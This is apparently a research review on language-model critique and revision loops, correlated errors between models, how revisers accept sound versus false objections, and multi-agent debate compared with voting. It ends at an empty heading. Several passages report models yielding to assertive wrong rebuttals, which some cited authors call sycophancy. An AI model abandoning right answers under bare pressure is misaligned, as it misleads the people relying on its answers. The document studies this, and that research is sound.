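A second model may not catch an error that it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (random choice would give 33%) and 42% on the other (random choice would give about 13%). Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong options more often, even after adjusting for whether both models came from the same company. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger share of them in common.

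Newer studies also found overlapping errors among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all missed six of 46 graduate-level science questions, though that sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

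These figures describe cases in which both models are wrong, so they don't show that a second model is usually useless. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but it is hard to know which model to trust.

Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and both are wrong on 120. The second model acts as a critic, reviewing the first model's answers and recommending its own whenever they differ. If the models choose the same wrong option on 60% of those 120 questions, the critic doesn't object to 72 errors. On the other 48, it rightly objects but recommends another wrong answer. It can correct the first model's remaining 80 errors, but it also objects to 80 right answers on questions it got wrong. A reviser that always followed the critic would therefore still score 80%. To score higher, the reviser would have to tell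 sound objections from unsound ones, or the critic would have to be better at checking answers than at producing them.

Choosing a critic from another family reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

joint acceptance = p1 · p2 + ρ · √(p1(1 − p1) · p2(1 − p2))

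Here p1 and p2 are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A small gain in accuracy can reduce the share of false claims that both models accept by as much as a considerable drop in ρ. For example, if each model accepts 10% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, but so does keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 8%.

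Gorbett and colleagues compared the errors of 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims. Most of their comparisons used simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity, so the rates may differ for written feedback. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families. On average, the less accurate model in a pair disagreed with about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

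### How to separate authorship, conversation and ability

Song proposes a factorial experiment that would vary the author, the reviewer and the conversation independently. It could start with right and wrong answers from three models of different ability to the same questions. Each model would review all three sets of answers, once in a fresh conversation and once with the answer placed in its own earlier turn, giving 18 combinations. The researchers would also need to measure how well each model reviews answers by a fourth model, and pass every review to the same reviser to compare correction and corruption rates.

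The effect of authorship would then be the difference between how models review their own answers and how they review others', after allowing for strict critics and for errors that are hard to detect. Suppose model A accepts 60% of its own errors and 50% of model B's, while B accepts 55% of its own and 45% of A's. On average, the models accept 57.5% of their own errors and 47.5% of each other's. Each model appears once as author and once as critic in both averages, so the 10-point difference can't be due to A being more lenient overall. Jin and colleagues compared verdicts this way in fresh conversations. Repeating the comparison with the answer placed in the critic's own turn would measure the effect of the conversation, and having one model do all the revising would show whether either effect changes final answers.

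## Do models follow good feedback and reject bad feedback?

A feedback loop can fail because the critic misses errors or objects to correct answers. It can also fail because the reviser ignores sound objections or accepts unsound ones. The correction and corruption rates don't distinguish between these failures, so a system with a poor critic and a system with a poor reviser could have the same rates.

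### The critic's part and the reviser's part

Suppose that the reviser changes an answer only when the critic objects to it. Let u be the share of wrong initial answers that receive a useful objection, meaning one that leads to the right answer if the reviser accepts it, and let a be the share of these objections that the reviser accepts. Let f be the share of right initial answers that receive a false objection, and let b be the share of those that the reviser accepts. Then

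c = u · a

γ = f · b

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly before feedback. The critic makes useful objections to 60% of the 200 wrong answers, and the reviser accepts 70% of these 120 objections, which corrects 84 answers. The critic also objects to 20% of the 800 right answers, and the reviser accepts half of these 160 objections, which corrupts 80 answers. The net gain is four answers, or 0.4 percentage points.

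The loop would gain 4.4 points if either the critic made half as many false objections or the reviser accepted false objections half as often. It would gain 4.0 points if the reviser accepted every useful objection.

For the loop to raise accuracy, the reviser has to favour useful objections by a large enough margin:

a / b > f · p0 / (u · (1 − p0))

The right-hand side is the number of false objections per useful one, which in the example is 160/120, or 1.33. The reviser accepts useful objections at a rate of 0.7 and false ones at a rate of 0.5, a ratio of 1.4, so it raises accuracy slightly. A reviser that accepted both kinds at the same rate would lower accuracy, whatever that rate was.

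Many of the experiments described so far provide little evidence about one of the two models, either the critic or the reviser. In *Self-Refine*, ChatGPT approved 94% of its own mathematics answers, so its skill as a reviser hardly affected the results. Ming and colleagues built malicious critics, so they could measure how often revisers accept false objections, but not how often an ordinary critic makes them.

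### Resistance to sound feedback

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested how well a reviser uses feedback when the critic is as good as they could make it. The critic was given the right answer and, for some tests, a full worked solution. It had to explain what was wrong without revealing the answer, and a program masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The reviser then tried again for up to ten rounds, each time given all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The loop stopped as soon as an answer was right, so the reviser could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

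Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. If the models had corrected a constant 40% of the remaining errors in each round, fewer than 1% of the initial errors would have survived ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues compared the results with the accuracy of an ideal reviser that used all the feedback successfully. The best models finished 15 to 25 points below this ideal on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. The revisers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning.

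More detailed feedback still helped a lot. The three Llama models received one of three kinds: a statement that the answer was wrong, an analysis that the reviser itself wrote after seeing the solution, or an analysis by GPT-4.1 mini. With GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, which was 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Both conditions allowed the same number of attempts and used the label to decide when to stop, so the difference comes from the content of the feedback. However, some of that content was part of the solution, because the mask covered only the final answer and not the intermediate steps.

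GPQA questions have four options, so a model told only that its answer is wrong could solve every question within four tries by ruling out each rejected option. But Maverick's accuracy was still about 86% after ten rounds. On other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues observed that models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the errors that the Claude models never corrected. Depending on the test and the model, it attributed between 63% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the reviser failed to use clear and accurate feedback. It attributed most of the rest to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Despite its name, feedback resistance includes cases where a model accepts the criticism but can't correct the error. That may be why no model exceeded 20% accuracy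 on a task that applied the rules of hexadecimal multiplication to ordinary numbers, although both Claude models were nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication.

Raising the randomness of sampling in each round made little difference. Accuracy rose when the model generated 25 answers per round, those it had already tried were discarded, and one of the others was picked at random, but it stayed below the target. This method makes better use of the feedback, but it also adds many fresh attempts.

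Jiang and colleagues also looked for the cause of this resistance. It had almost no relation to the number of reasoning steps a problem needed, and it didn't depend on how familiar the subject was, which they estimated from Wikipedia page views. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a common set of impossible problems doesn't explain it either. The models' own responses didn't reveal the problem, since they claimed to understand the feedback in more than 95% of cases.

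Confidence did predict resistance, Jiang and colleagues conclude in the published abstract, although an earlier version had listed overconfidence among the causes they ruled out. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt, grouped them by final answer and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the probability of group i. Entropy is zero when all the answers agree. At low entropy, feedback corrected almost none of the errors, while at higher entropy it corrected 40% to 80%. Part of this relationship may be built into the measure. The 50 answers came after the model had read the feedback, so a model that ignores feedback and repeats its wrong answer will have low entropy for that reason alone.

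These experiments show that a reviser can fail to use good feedback, so some feedback loops would fall short even with an excellent critic. They don't show whether a reviser can tell good feedback from bad, because the reviser never received a false objection and a model that accepted all the feedback would have done well.

### Rebuttals to right and wrong answers

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how models respond to both good and bad feedback. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets. The researchers picked questions on which another model disagreed, then presented that model's answer as a rebuttal. About half of the initial answers were right. When the initial answer was wrong, the rebuttal always supported the right option.

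Three of the rebuttals used a neutral instruction to assess the information. One included the other model's full reasoning, one about half of it, and one only its answer. Three others imitated the tone of a casual user. In a separate condition, the model compared its own answer with the other model's side by side and chose between them.

The table shows how often, on average, the eight models ended up with the other answer. The first two columns of figures correspond to a and b. The last column combines these rates with the critic from the worked example, which makes 120 useful and 160 false objections per 1,000 questions. That column is only an illustration, since models disagree on these questions.

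| How the other answer appeared | Accepted when initial answer was wrong | Accepted when initial answer was right | Difference (points) | Effect on accuracy with the example critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 21.1 | +0.7 |
| Half of the reasoning | 51.9% | 34.3% | 17.6 | +0.7 |
| Answer only, neutral | 31.7% | 16.4% | 15.2 | +1.2 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is…" | 64.5% | 42.5% | 22.0 | +0.9 |
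| Casual remark on where the reasoning diverged | 58.8% | 38.1% | 20.8 | +1.0 |
| "The answer should be…" | 92.9% | 75.7% | 17.1 | −1.0 |
| Side-by-side comparison | 55.7% | 31.1% | 24.6 | +1.7 |

In every condition, models abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones. Adding reasoning to the feedback made them abandon both more often. Compared with giving the answer alone, giving full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 31.7% to 66.4% and of wrong answers from 16.4% to 45.2%.

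Kim and Khashabi use the difference between the two acceptance rates to measure which rebuttals improve accuracy. This works for their sample because about half of the initial answers were right. When more of the initial answers are right, accepting false objections lowers overall accuracy more, and the ranking can change. The neutral rebuttal without reasoning has the smallest difference in the table, yet with the example critic it does better than any other rebuttal and is second only to the side-by-side comparison.

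The most persuasive rebuttal was "The answer should be…", which gives no reason. Kim and Khashabi attribute its effect to casual assertiveness. The wording of the neutral rebuttals may also have mattered, because they included an instruction to consider the model's own earlier analysis before choosing, unlike the casual ones. A model may also have treated the statement as an instruction to give that answer.

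The side-by-side comparison had the largest average difference between how often models accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, but its advantage over full rebuttals came from just two models. The difference rose from 11.3 to 26.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B and from 22.4 to 35.8 for Llama-4-Scout. Across the other six models, it hardly changed on average. Most of those six accepted the other answer less often whether it was right or wrong, so the format made them more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

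Some evidence suggests that the quality of an argument affects whether a model changes its answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both sides' reasoning in 319 of the full rebuttals on a 25-point scale. When the model receiving the rebuttal changed its answer, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher than the original on average, and when it didn't, the original scored 2.58 points higher. Both average differences are small relative to the scores' standard deviations of 6 to 7 points.

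### Confidence, and sight of the earlier answer

How much feedback should change a model's confidence in its answer depends on how confident the model already was and how reliable the critic is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, models chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy. The researchers compared the models' change in confidence with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes.

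Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time recommends A. The probability that B is right falls to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so the model should keep B with less confidence. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, the probability would fall to 0.31 and the model should switch. Advice in favour of B from the 70% adviser would raise the probability to 0.90. Opposing advice therefore moves even an ideal reasoner further than supporting advice in this case, by 17 points compared with 10. To allow for this, the researchers divided each observed change by the ideal one, and they found that models gave opposing advice far too much weight compared with supporting advice.

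The same models also tended to keep an answer they could see, as the previous section described. Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, never changed a visible answer unless the advice opposed it. The same model can therefore give up an answer too easily or keep it too firmly, depending partly on what is in the prompt.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) examined this loyalty with Qwen3.5-27B and questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, each cut to four options. Ni recorded the model's first answer and reasoning, then showed it advice from "another participant". In some conditions the model first saw its own reasoning again, presented either as its previous turn or as someone else's solution. The advice named an option, either with or without an argument for it. The table gives results for 100 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time.

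| What came before the advice | Abandoned right answers: no advice / bare wrong note / wrong note with argument | Corrected wrong answers: no advice / bare correct note / correct note with argument |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2% / 27.6% / 40.2% | 21.4% / 80.2% / 95.0% |
| Own reasoning and answer | 2.1% / 1.9% / 20.5% | 8.5% / 23.3% / 71.4% |
| Same text, attributed to another participant | 0.0% / 1.0% / 16.1% | 15.7% / 44.8% / 80.0% |
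| Own answer only | 3.7% / 8.4% / 30.9% | 29.6% / 43.9% / 89.7% |

Replaying the model's earlier reasoning made it less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong. With the replay, a bare wrong note did almost no harm, but a bare correct note fixed only 23.3% of errors, down from 80.2%. Some of that drop occurred because the replay also made the model change fewer answers when it received no advice. After subtracting the changes made without advice, the drop was still 40 percentage points, with a wide 95% range of 15 to 64.

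The protection doesn't seem to depend on presenting the text as the model's own. The same text protected right answers about equally well when Ni attributed it to somebody else, although Ni can't rule out a difference of around five points. Seeing a complete argument for an answer may be enough to make a model less likely to change that answer.

A new argument can still change the model's answer. When the model could see its own reasoning, it corrected 71.4% of its errors after a correct note that included an argument, about three times as many as after a correct note without one. Including an argument also made a wrong note far more likely to mislead the model. In an ordinary feedback loop, the earlier answer usually stays in the conversation, so a critic that explains its objections is likely to cause more corrections than one that only disagrees, but also more changes from right answers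 to wrong ones.

Resistance to feedback is more useful when the feedback is worse, so whether replay is worthwhile depends on the critic. If Ni's rates applied to the critic in the worked example, bare notes would raise accuracy by 5.2 points without replay and 2.5 with it. If that critic made twice as many false objections, the gains would be 0.8 points without replay and 2.2 with it.

Ni also tested the same advice at different places in the prompt, using 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in every screening test. Without advice, the model missed 0.9% of them. A wrong note with no argument caused the most errors when it came just before the model answered (21.7%, compared with 10.9% when it was in the system message at the start). When the note included a false argument, the pattern reversed, and error rates ranged from 40.4% after the options to 67.2% before the question.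 Moving the advice from the end of the system message to the start of the user's message, which comes right after it, changed the error rate by only a few points.

Confident notes raised the error rate by 16 points more than hedged ones, and attributing the note to a professor or the session's organiser instead of another participant added about 10 points. Both effects were larger when the note included an argument. Length alone doesn't explain the effect of arguments, because adding unrelated sentences to a note without an argument lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points.

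Qwen3.5-27B may be unusually easy to sway. Ni cites a study in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of its right answers, compared with under 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The answer key is another weakness, since a model used to check it disputed 11.2% of the answers. After Ni excluded those questions, the replay still seemed to protect right answers from false arguments, but the effect was no longer statistically reliable when the text appeared as the model's own turn.

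### Feedback from users, and two ways to judge it

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied longer answers and feedback from people. They extracted 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user complained about a response, and kept only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question. A reviser then wrote two improved versions of each response, one with the user's feedback and one without it. Because both versions were revised, comparing them measures what the feedback added beyond revision alone.

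The large reviser, Gemini 3 Flash, resolved 70% of the issues without feedback and 89% with it. The small one, Qwen3-8B, went from 26% to 53%. The researchers also created cases with a known error by taking good answers to difficult prompts and planting a mistake in each, such as a reversed condition in a program. Feedback that explained the fix raised the share of repaired answers from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large reviser and from 49.2% to 80.8% for the small one.

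Less specific feedback helped less. Identifying the problem without giving the fix added about 6 points for the large reviser and 17 for the small one. Saying only that something was wrong added about 3 and 10. The answers that received this feedback were all faulty, so the study doesn't measure how often the same revisers would accept a false complaint.

The same revisions gave the opposite result when a judge saw both versions of each reply to a real user and picked the better one. For the large reviser, the judge preferred the version made without feedback in 55.4% of cases and the version made with feedback in 32.5%. For the small reviser, the figures were 51.8% and 35.0%. The rest were ties.

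Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge in both tests, so the reversal came from its instructions and the information it had. In the first test, it read the user's feedback and decided whether the revision addressed it. In the second, it saw only the conversation and two unlabelled responses. It had to notice that one still contained the error, and if it didn't, that response could win by being more polished.

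Some of those preferences may have been reasonable, because both versions often fixed the problem and the unaided one could be better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at cases in which only the version made with feedback fixed the problem. With real users, the judge picked that version 34% of the time for the large reviser and 54% for the small one. With planted errors, the figures were 54.6% and 80.8%.

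These figures suggest that a judge has trouble recognizing errors that a similar model could not fix without help. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged Qwen's repairs well but struggled with errors that Gemini 3 Flash had failed to fix. Qwen was only 67.6% accurate when judging its own pairs. Style also contributed. Revisions made with feedback changed content more, and tone and formatting less, than revisions made without it.

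The first test has its own bias, because a judge that checks whether a revision follows the feedback will reward compliance even if the user was mistaken. The judge agreed well with human annotators on planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On real conversations, kappa was only 0.24. There were no human verdicts for the side-by-side comparisons, which annotators found too difficult. The evidence that feedback helped, and that the judge missed the improvement, is therefore much stronger for planted errors than for the 70% to 89% result.

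Changing the judge can also reverse a verdict on the same question. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) had models revise their reasoning after criticism. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to filter the criticism well when GPT-4o judged its responses, but it was rated as often giving in when GPT-5.2 judged the same responses.

### How to tell discrimination from yielding and resisting

Chang and Geng sort models into four groups using the corruption rate, with a threshold of 25%, and the ratio of answers that criticism corrupted to answers it corrected, with a threshold of 1. A model below both thresholds is "discerning", and one above both is "sycophantic". A "cautious" model rarely abandons right answers but corrects even fewer wrong ones, and a "volatile" model often abandons right answers but corrects even more wrong ones.

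The ratio of corruptions to corrections depends on baseline accuracy as well as on how the model responds to criticism. The loop in the first section's break-even example corrects 40% of wrong answers and corrupts 5% of right ones. It would count as discerning at a baseline of 60% and as cautious at 95%, even though the model responds to criticism the same way in both cases.

Comparing the two acceptance rates directly avoids this problem. A reviser that accepts 90% of useful objections and 90% of false ones is not distinguishing between them, and neither is one that accepts 5% of each. To discriminate, it must accept useful objections more often than false ones. A change of prompt improves discrimination if it raises acceptance of useful objections without raising acceptance of false ones, or lowers acceptance of false ones alone. When the advice was a bare note, Ni's replay lowered both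 rates, so it met neither condition.

But a gap can appear even if the reviser never assesses the feedback. Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so they may abandon them more readily under any pressure. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, the gap was 22.0 points for "Are you sure? I think the answer is…" and 21.1 points for a full argument, so the other model's reasoning did not widen it. The models could have produced the first gap by checking the suggested option themselves or by giving up answers they already doubted.

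A stronger test would hold the initial answer fixed and vary only the soundness of the feedback. Researchers could take 400 questions that a model answered wrongly and give it an argument for the right option on a random half and an argument for a different wrong option on the rest. The arguments should match in length, tone and confidence. A model that adopted the suggested option 70% of the time in the first group and 65% in the second would be accepting most arguments, sound or not, while rates of 15% and 10% would indicate general resistance to feedback. Rates of 70% and 15% would be good evidence that the model can tell a sound argument from an unsound one. The researchers would also need to give the model false objections to its right answers, and neutral requests to reconsider them, to subtract the changes it would have made anyway.

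## Does discussion between models add anything to a vote?

In multi-agent debate, each model instance, or agent, critiques the other agents' answers and revises its own. The vote that usually follows can raise accuracy even if the agents never read one another's work, so any test of discussion has to subtract the gain from voting alone.

### Why a vote helps on its own

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and five agents answer it independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right when at least three of them are. The chance of exactly three right answers is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346, the chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259, and the chance of five is 0.6⁵ = 0.078. Adding these, the vote is right 68.3% of the time without any discussion.

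Voting magnifies the agents' existing tendency. If each were right only 40% of the time, the vote would be right 31.7% of the time. With more than two options, the right answer can win without a majority if agents choose it more often than any single wrong answer.

The calculation assumes that the agents make their mistakes independently, which copies of one model rarely do. If ρ is the correlation between any two voters' errors, K voters are worth about as much as

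K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five voters with ρ = 0.5 count as 5/3, or 1.67. Adding more voters barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for votes. A simple case shows the same effect in votes. Suppose that on half the questions the five agents all give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time, and on the other half they answer independently, each with the same 60% accuracy. The correlation is 0.5 and the vote is right 64.1% of the time, so half the gain from voting is lost.

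Discussion makes agents' answers more alike. If five agents talked until they always agreed, a vote among them would be no better than asking one of them. If each agent started at 60% accuracy, discussion would have to raise that to 68.3% just to match a vote taken at the start.

### The same agents before and after debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks and compared a vote over their initial answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. The table gives average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

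| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on initial answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

With both models, two rounds of debate did better than a single agent, but a vote on the five initial answers did better still, even though each round of debate added five more answers. Huang and colleagues' early comparison, which matched the number of answers, also favoured the vote.

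The effect of debate varied widely between tasks. Qwen's average score fell after debate because of two mathematics tests. After two rounds, the vote's score fell from 99% to 76% on simple arithmetic and from 94.0% to 88.7% on GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, the vote after two rounds matched or beat the initial vote, by 1.3 points on average, a gap small enough to be noise. Llama's initial vote beat its vote after debate on five of the seven benchmarks.

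Choi and colleagues also gave the agents different roles, such as doctor or programmer. With these roles, the best debate scored 84.2% on professional medicine questions and the vote scored 82.4%. On GSM8K, the vote stayed ahead of the best debate, 93.7% to 89.0%. Discussion may therefore add something when agents approach a question differently, but the evidence here is one small lead on one subject.

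### Two theorems that seem to disagree

To explain their results, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts. Say an agent starts with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. It then reads the answer of a peer with the same belief and adds one count for whatever that peer chose. With probability 0.6 the peer is right and the counts become 4 to 2, a belief of 0.667. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong and they become 3 to 3, a belief of 0.5. The average is

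0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

which is where the agent began. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Individual debates can go well or badly, but on average the agent ends up no closer to the truth.

The theorem covers any number of answer options and peers, provided that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. If the peer in the example had a belief of 0.8, the agent's belief would rise to 0.633 on average. The model also assumes that an agent only counts answers. A sound argument therefore influences the agent no more than an unsound one, so the agent resembles a reviser that can't tell good feedback from bad.

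This result concerns the agents' average accuracy, which can stay the same while the vote gets worse because the agents grow more alike. Choi and colleagues found that mean accuracy was nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. Qwen's arithmetic scores fit this account less easily. If the agents had merely come to agree, the vote would have scored about as well as a single agent, 81.4%, but after three rounds it was right on only 67% of questions.

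The theorem also suggests that debate would work better if agents abandoned right answers less often. When ground-truth labels were used to lock in right answers, debate averaged about 82% to 84% accuracy. In a version that needs no labels, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised Qwen's two-round average to 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

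*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion, that debate beats the initial vote. In its model, each question has a true interpretation, which the paper calls a latent concept. Each agent estimates which interpretation would make the responses it has read most likely, rather than just counting them. The proof assumes that responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed, and that the true interpretation leads to right answers more often than any other. It also requires a "correct seed", which is at least one initial response that fits the true interpretation better than any false one.

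Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Choi and colleagues assume that right and wrong responses have equal influence. Hu and colleagues assume that a good response carries information that moves other agents towards the truth. Which theorem applies therefore depends on whether models can distinguish sound reasoning from unsound reasoning.

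A correct seed may also not be enough. Suppose two interpretations seem equally plausible from the question alone. The seed is a response that is twice as likely under the true interpretation, and two other responses are each twice as likely under the false one. Multiplying the ratios gives 2 × ½ × ½ = ½, so belief in the true interpretation falls from a half to a third. The seed has to outweigh the wrong responses, which is harder when several agents share an error. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same kind of model to warn that correlated responses can entrench a shared misconception.

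In Hu and colleagues' experiments, seven agents debated for up to ten rounds on six benchmarks, most of which test models as judges. Debate beat the initial vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one. The largest gain was 4.1 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the largest loss was 7.8 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemini gained on all six benchmarks, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. The vote used only seven answers per question, which gave debate an advantage. On one benchmark, the seven agents were usually either all correct or all wrong by the second round.

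Which theorem applies may depend on the language model. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate added little to a vote for Qwen2.5-3B but gave a persistent gain for the newer Qwen3-4B under the same procedure. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) extends the counting model by letting each agent criticise what it has read before answering. If that criticism favours the correct answer even slightly, belief in that answer tends to rise and the martingale result no longer holds.

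*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges of whether a student's answer was right. The models could see the reference answer. Debate lowered their accuracy in every configuration tested, and voting added only 0.06 percentage points to the best judges' accuracy of about 89%.

### Replacing what the agents read

A drop in accuracy after debate could come from the peers' reasoning, or just from a longer prompt and a request to revise. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated these causes with two controls. Teams of ten identical agents answered a question and then revised twice. In debate, each agent read the reasoning of the other nine. In the noise control, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. In isolated revision, it saw only its own previous answer. All three conditions produced 30 answers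 per question and ended in a vote among the ten agents.

The tests were GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult MMLU subjects. The table shows the agents' average accuracy after their last revision, followed by the accuracy of their vote.

| Model and test | One initial answer | Debate | Noise | Isolated revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
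| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 56.1 → 58.8% | 55.1 → 63.2% | 54.0 → 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 36.9 → 39.3% | 26.2 → 40.3% | 32.2 → 41.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 14.4 → 20.7% | 25.3 → 31.3% | 37.3 → 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 59.9 → 60.7% | 61.7 → 65.0% | 62.2 → 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 43.8 → 45.0% | 39.8 → 43.7% | 42.4 → 47.7% |
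| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 59.0 → 62.0% | 61.8 → 65.3% | 63.5 → 65.3% |

Isolated revision gave a better final vote than debate in all six rows, although Llama's two differences were not statistically significant. However, the average agent was more accurate after debate in three of the six. For example, Llama's agents averaged 36.9% on GSM-Hard after debate and 32.2% after revising alone, but voting added only 2.4 points after debate, compared with 8.8 after revising alone. Debate improved these agents' individual answers but also made them less independent, which lowered the vote's accuracy by more than the improvement raised it.

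Other measurements support this. After debate on GSM-Hard, an average of 83.5% of Qwen's agents gave their team's most common answer, compared with 73.0% after isolated revision. Qwen's agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round 73.4% of the time when they read responses from nine peers and 69.4% when they read responses from two. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this sycophancy, but the measure also counts agents that checked the majority's answer and found it right.

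Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard is weak evidence against debate, because answers on that test were limited to 350 tokens and reading its peers' answers led the model to write longer ones. When Bertalanič and Fortuna tried the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of Ministral's answers became unreadable, so they raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for that test.

The study also found evidence that revision helps. At least one of Qwen's ten initial answers was right on only 39.7% of GSM-Hard problems, so no vote over those answers could have scored higher. The vote after isolated revision scored 61.0%, at least 21 points more than any method of picking among the first answers could have. Some of that gain may come from the first prompt, which limited answers to four lines. A single agent given ten times the output allowance and told to check its work did at least as well as the debating team, using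 far fewer tokens.

### Samples, thinking time and coordination

Debate generates more answers, gives each agent more time to work, and lets agents exchange messages, all at the same time. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) separates these changes according to which model calls can read which outputs. "More samples" means independent answers combined by a fixed rule such as a vote. "More thinking" means one long run that reads only its own earlier work. A system counts as "more agents" only if at least one run can read another's output.

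Under this method, a researcher who claims that communication helped must show that the system beat a baseline without communication that used at least as many resources. To claim that communication didn't help, the researcher only needs to show that the system tied with or lost to a baseline without communication that used no more resources than the system. Choi and colleagues' vote qualifies as the second kind of baseline because its five answers are the ones the debate started from.

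Because debating agents also spend tokens on reading, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens as a debate among K agents:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

T is the number of rounds, counting the initial answers as the first, and r is the share of a call's tokens that belong to the answer. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt (r = 0.5), the agents write ten answers and read 20 messages. Each message has half as many tokens as a fresh attempt, so the debate uses as many tokens as 20 fresh attempts. If each attempt were independently right 60% of the time on a two-way question, a vote over 20 would be right 81.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% for five. Correlation between attempts would shrink that advantage, but a vote that uses as many tokens as the debate is still a much stronger baseline than the usual comparison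 suggests.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used this approach to audit nine published studies of multi-agent systems. The systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a repeated-sampling baseline, but 53 of those gains disappeared against that stronger baseline. Across all comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 points less accurate than the baseline. This average covers multi-agent methods in general, including designs other than debate.

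In a controlled test on MMLU-Pro, debate scored 1.5 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens. All the agents in that test read the same question. *PACE* proves that messages can't add information about the answer in this situation, because a perfect reader could work out everything in them from the question. Real models are far from perfect readers, so they may still reason better with more text to work from. Any such benefit comes from extra computation, which agents can also get without exchanging messages.

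Agents have a clearer reason to communicate when each holds different evidence. For example, if three agents each know one random bit and must say whether the sum is odd, they can work out the answer only by pooling all three bits. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested Hidden Profile, a task that splits the evidence among agents. Debate beat a smaller group of agents that didn't communicate, but it did worse than a version with mismatched messages and worse than guessing among the four options. The model in this experiment evidently failed to use the evidence even when the task required agents to share it.

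### Private feedback before the vote

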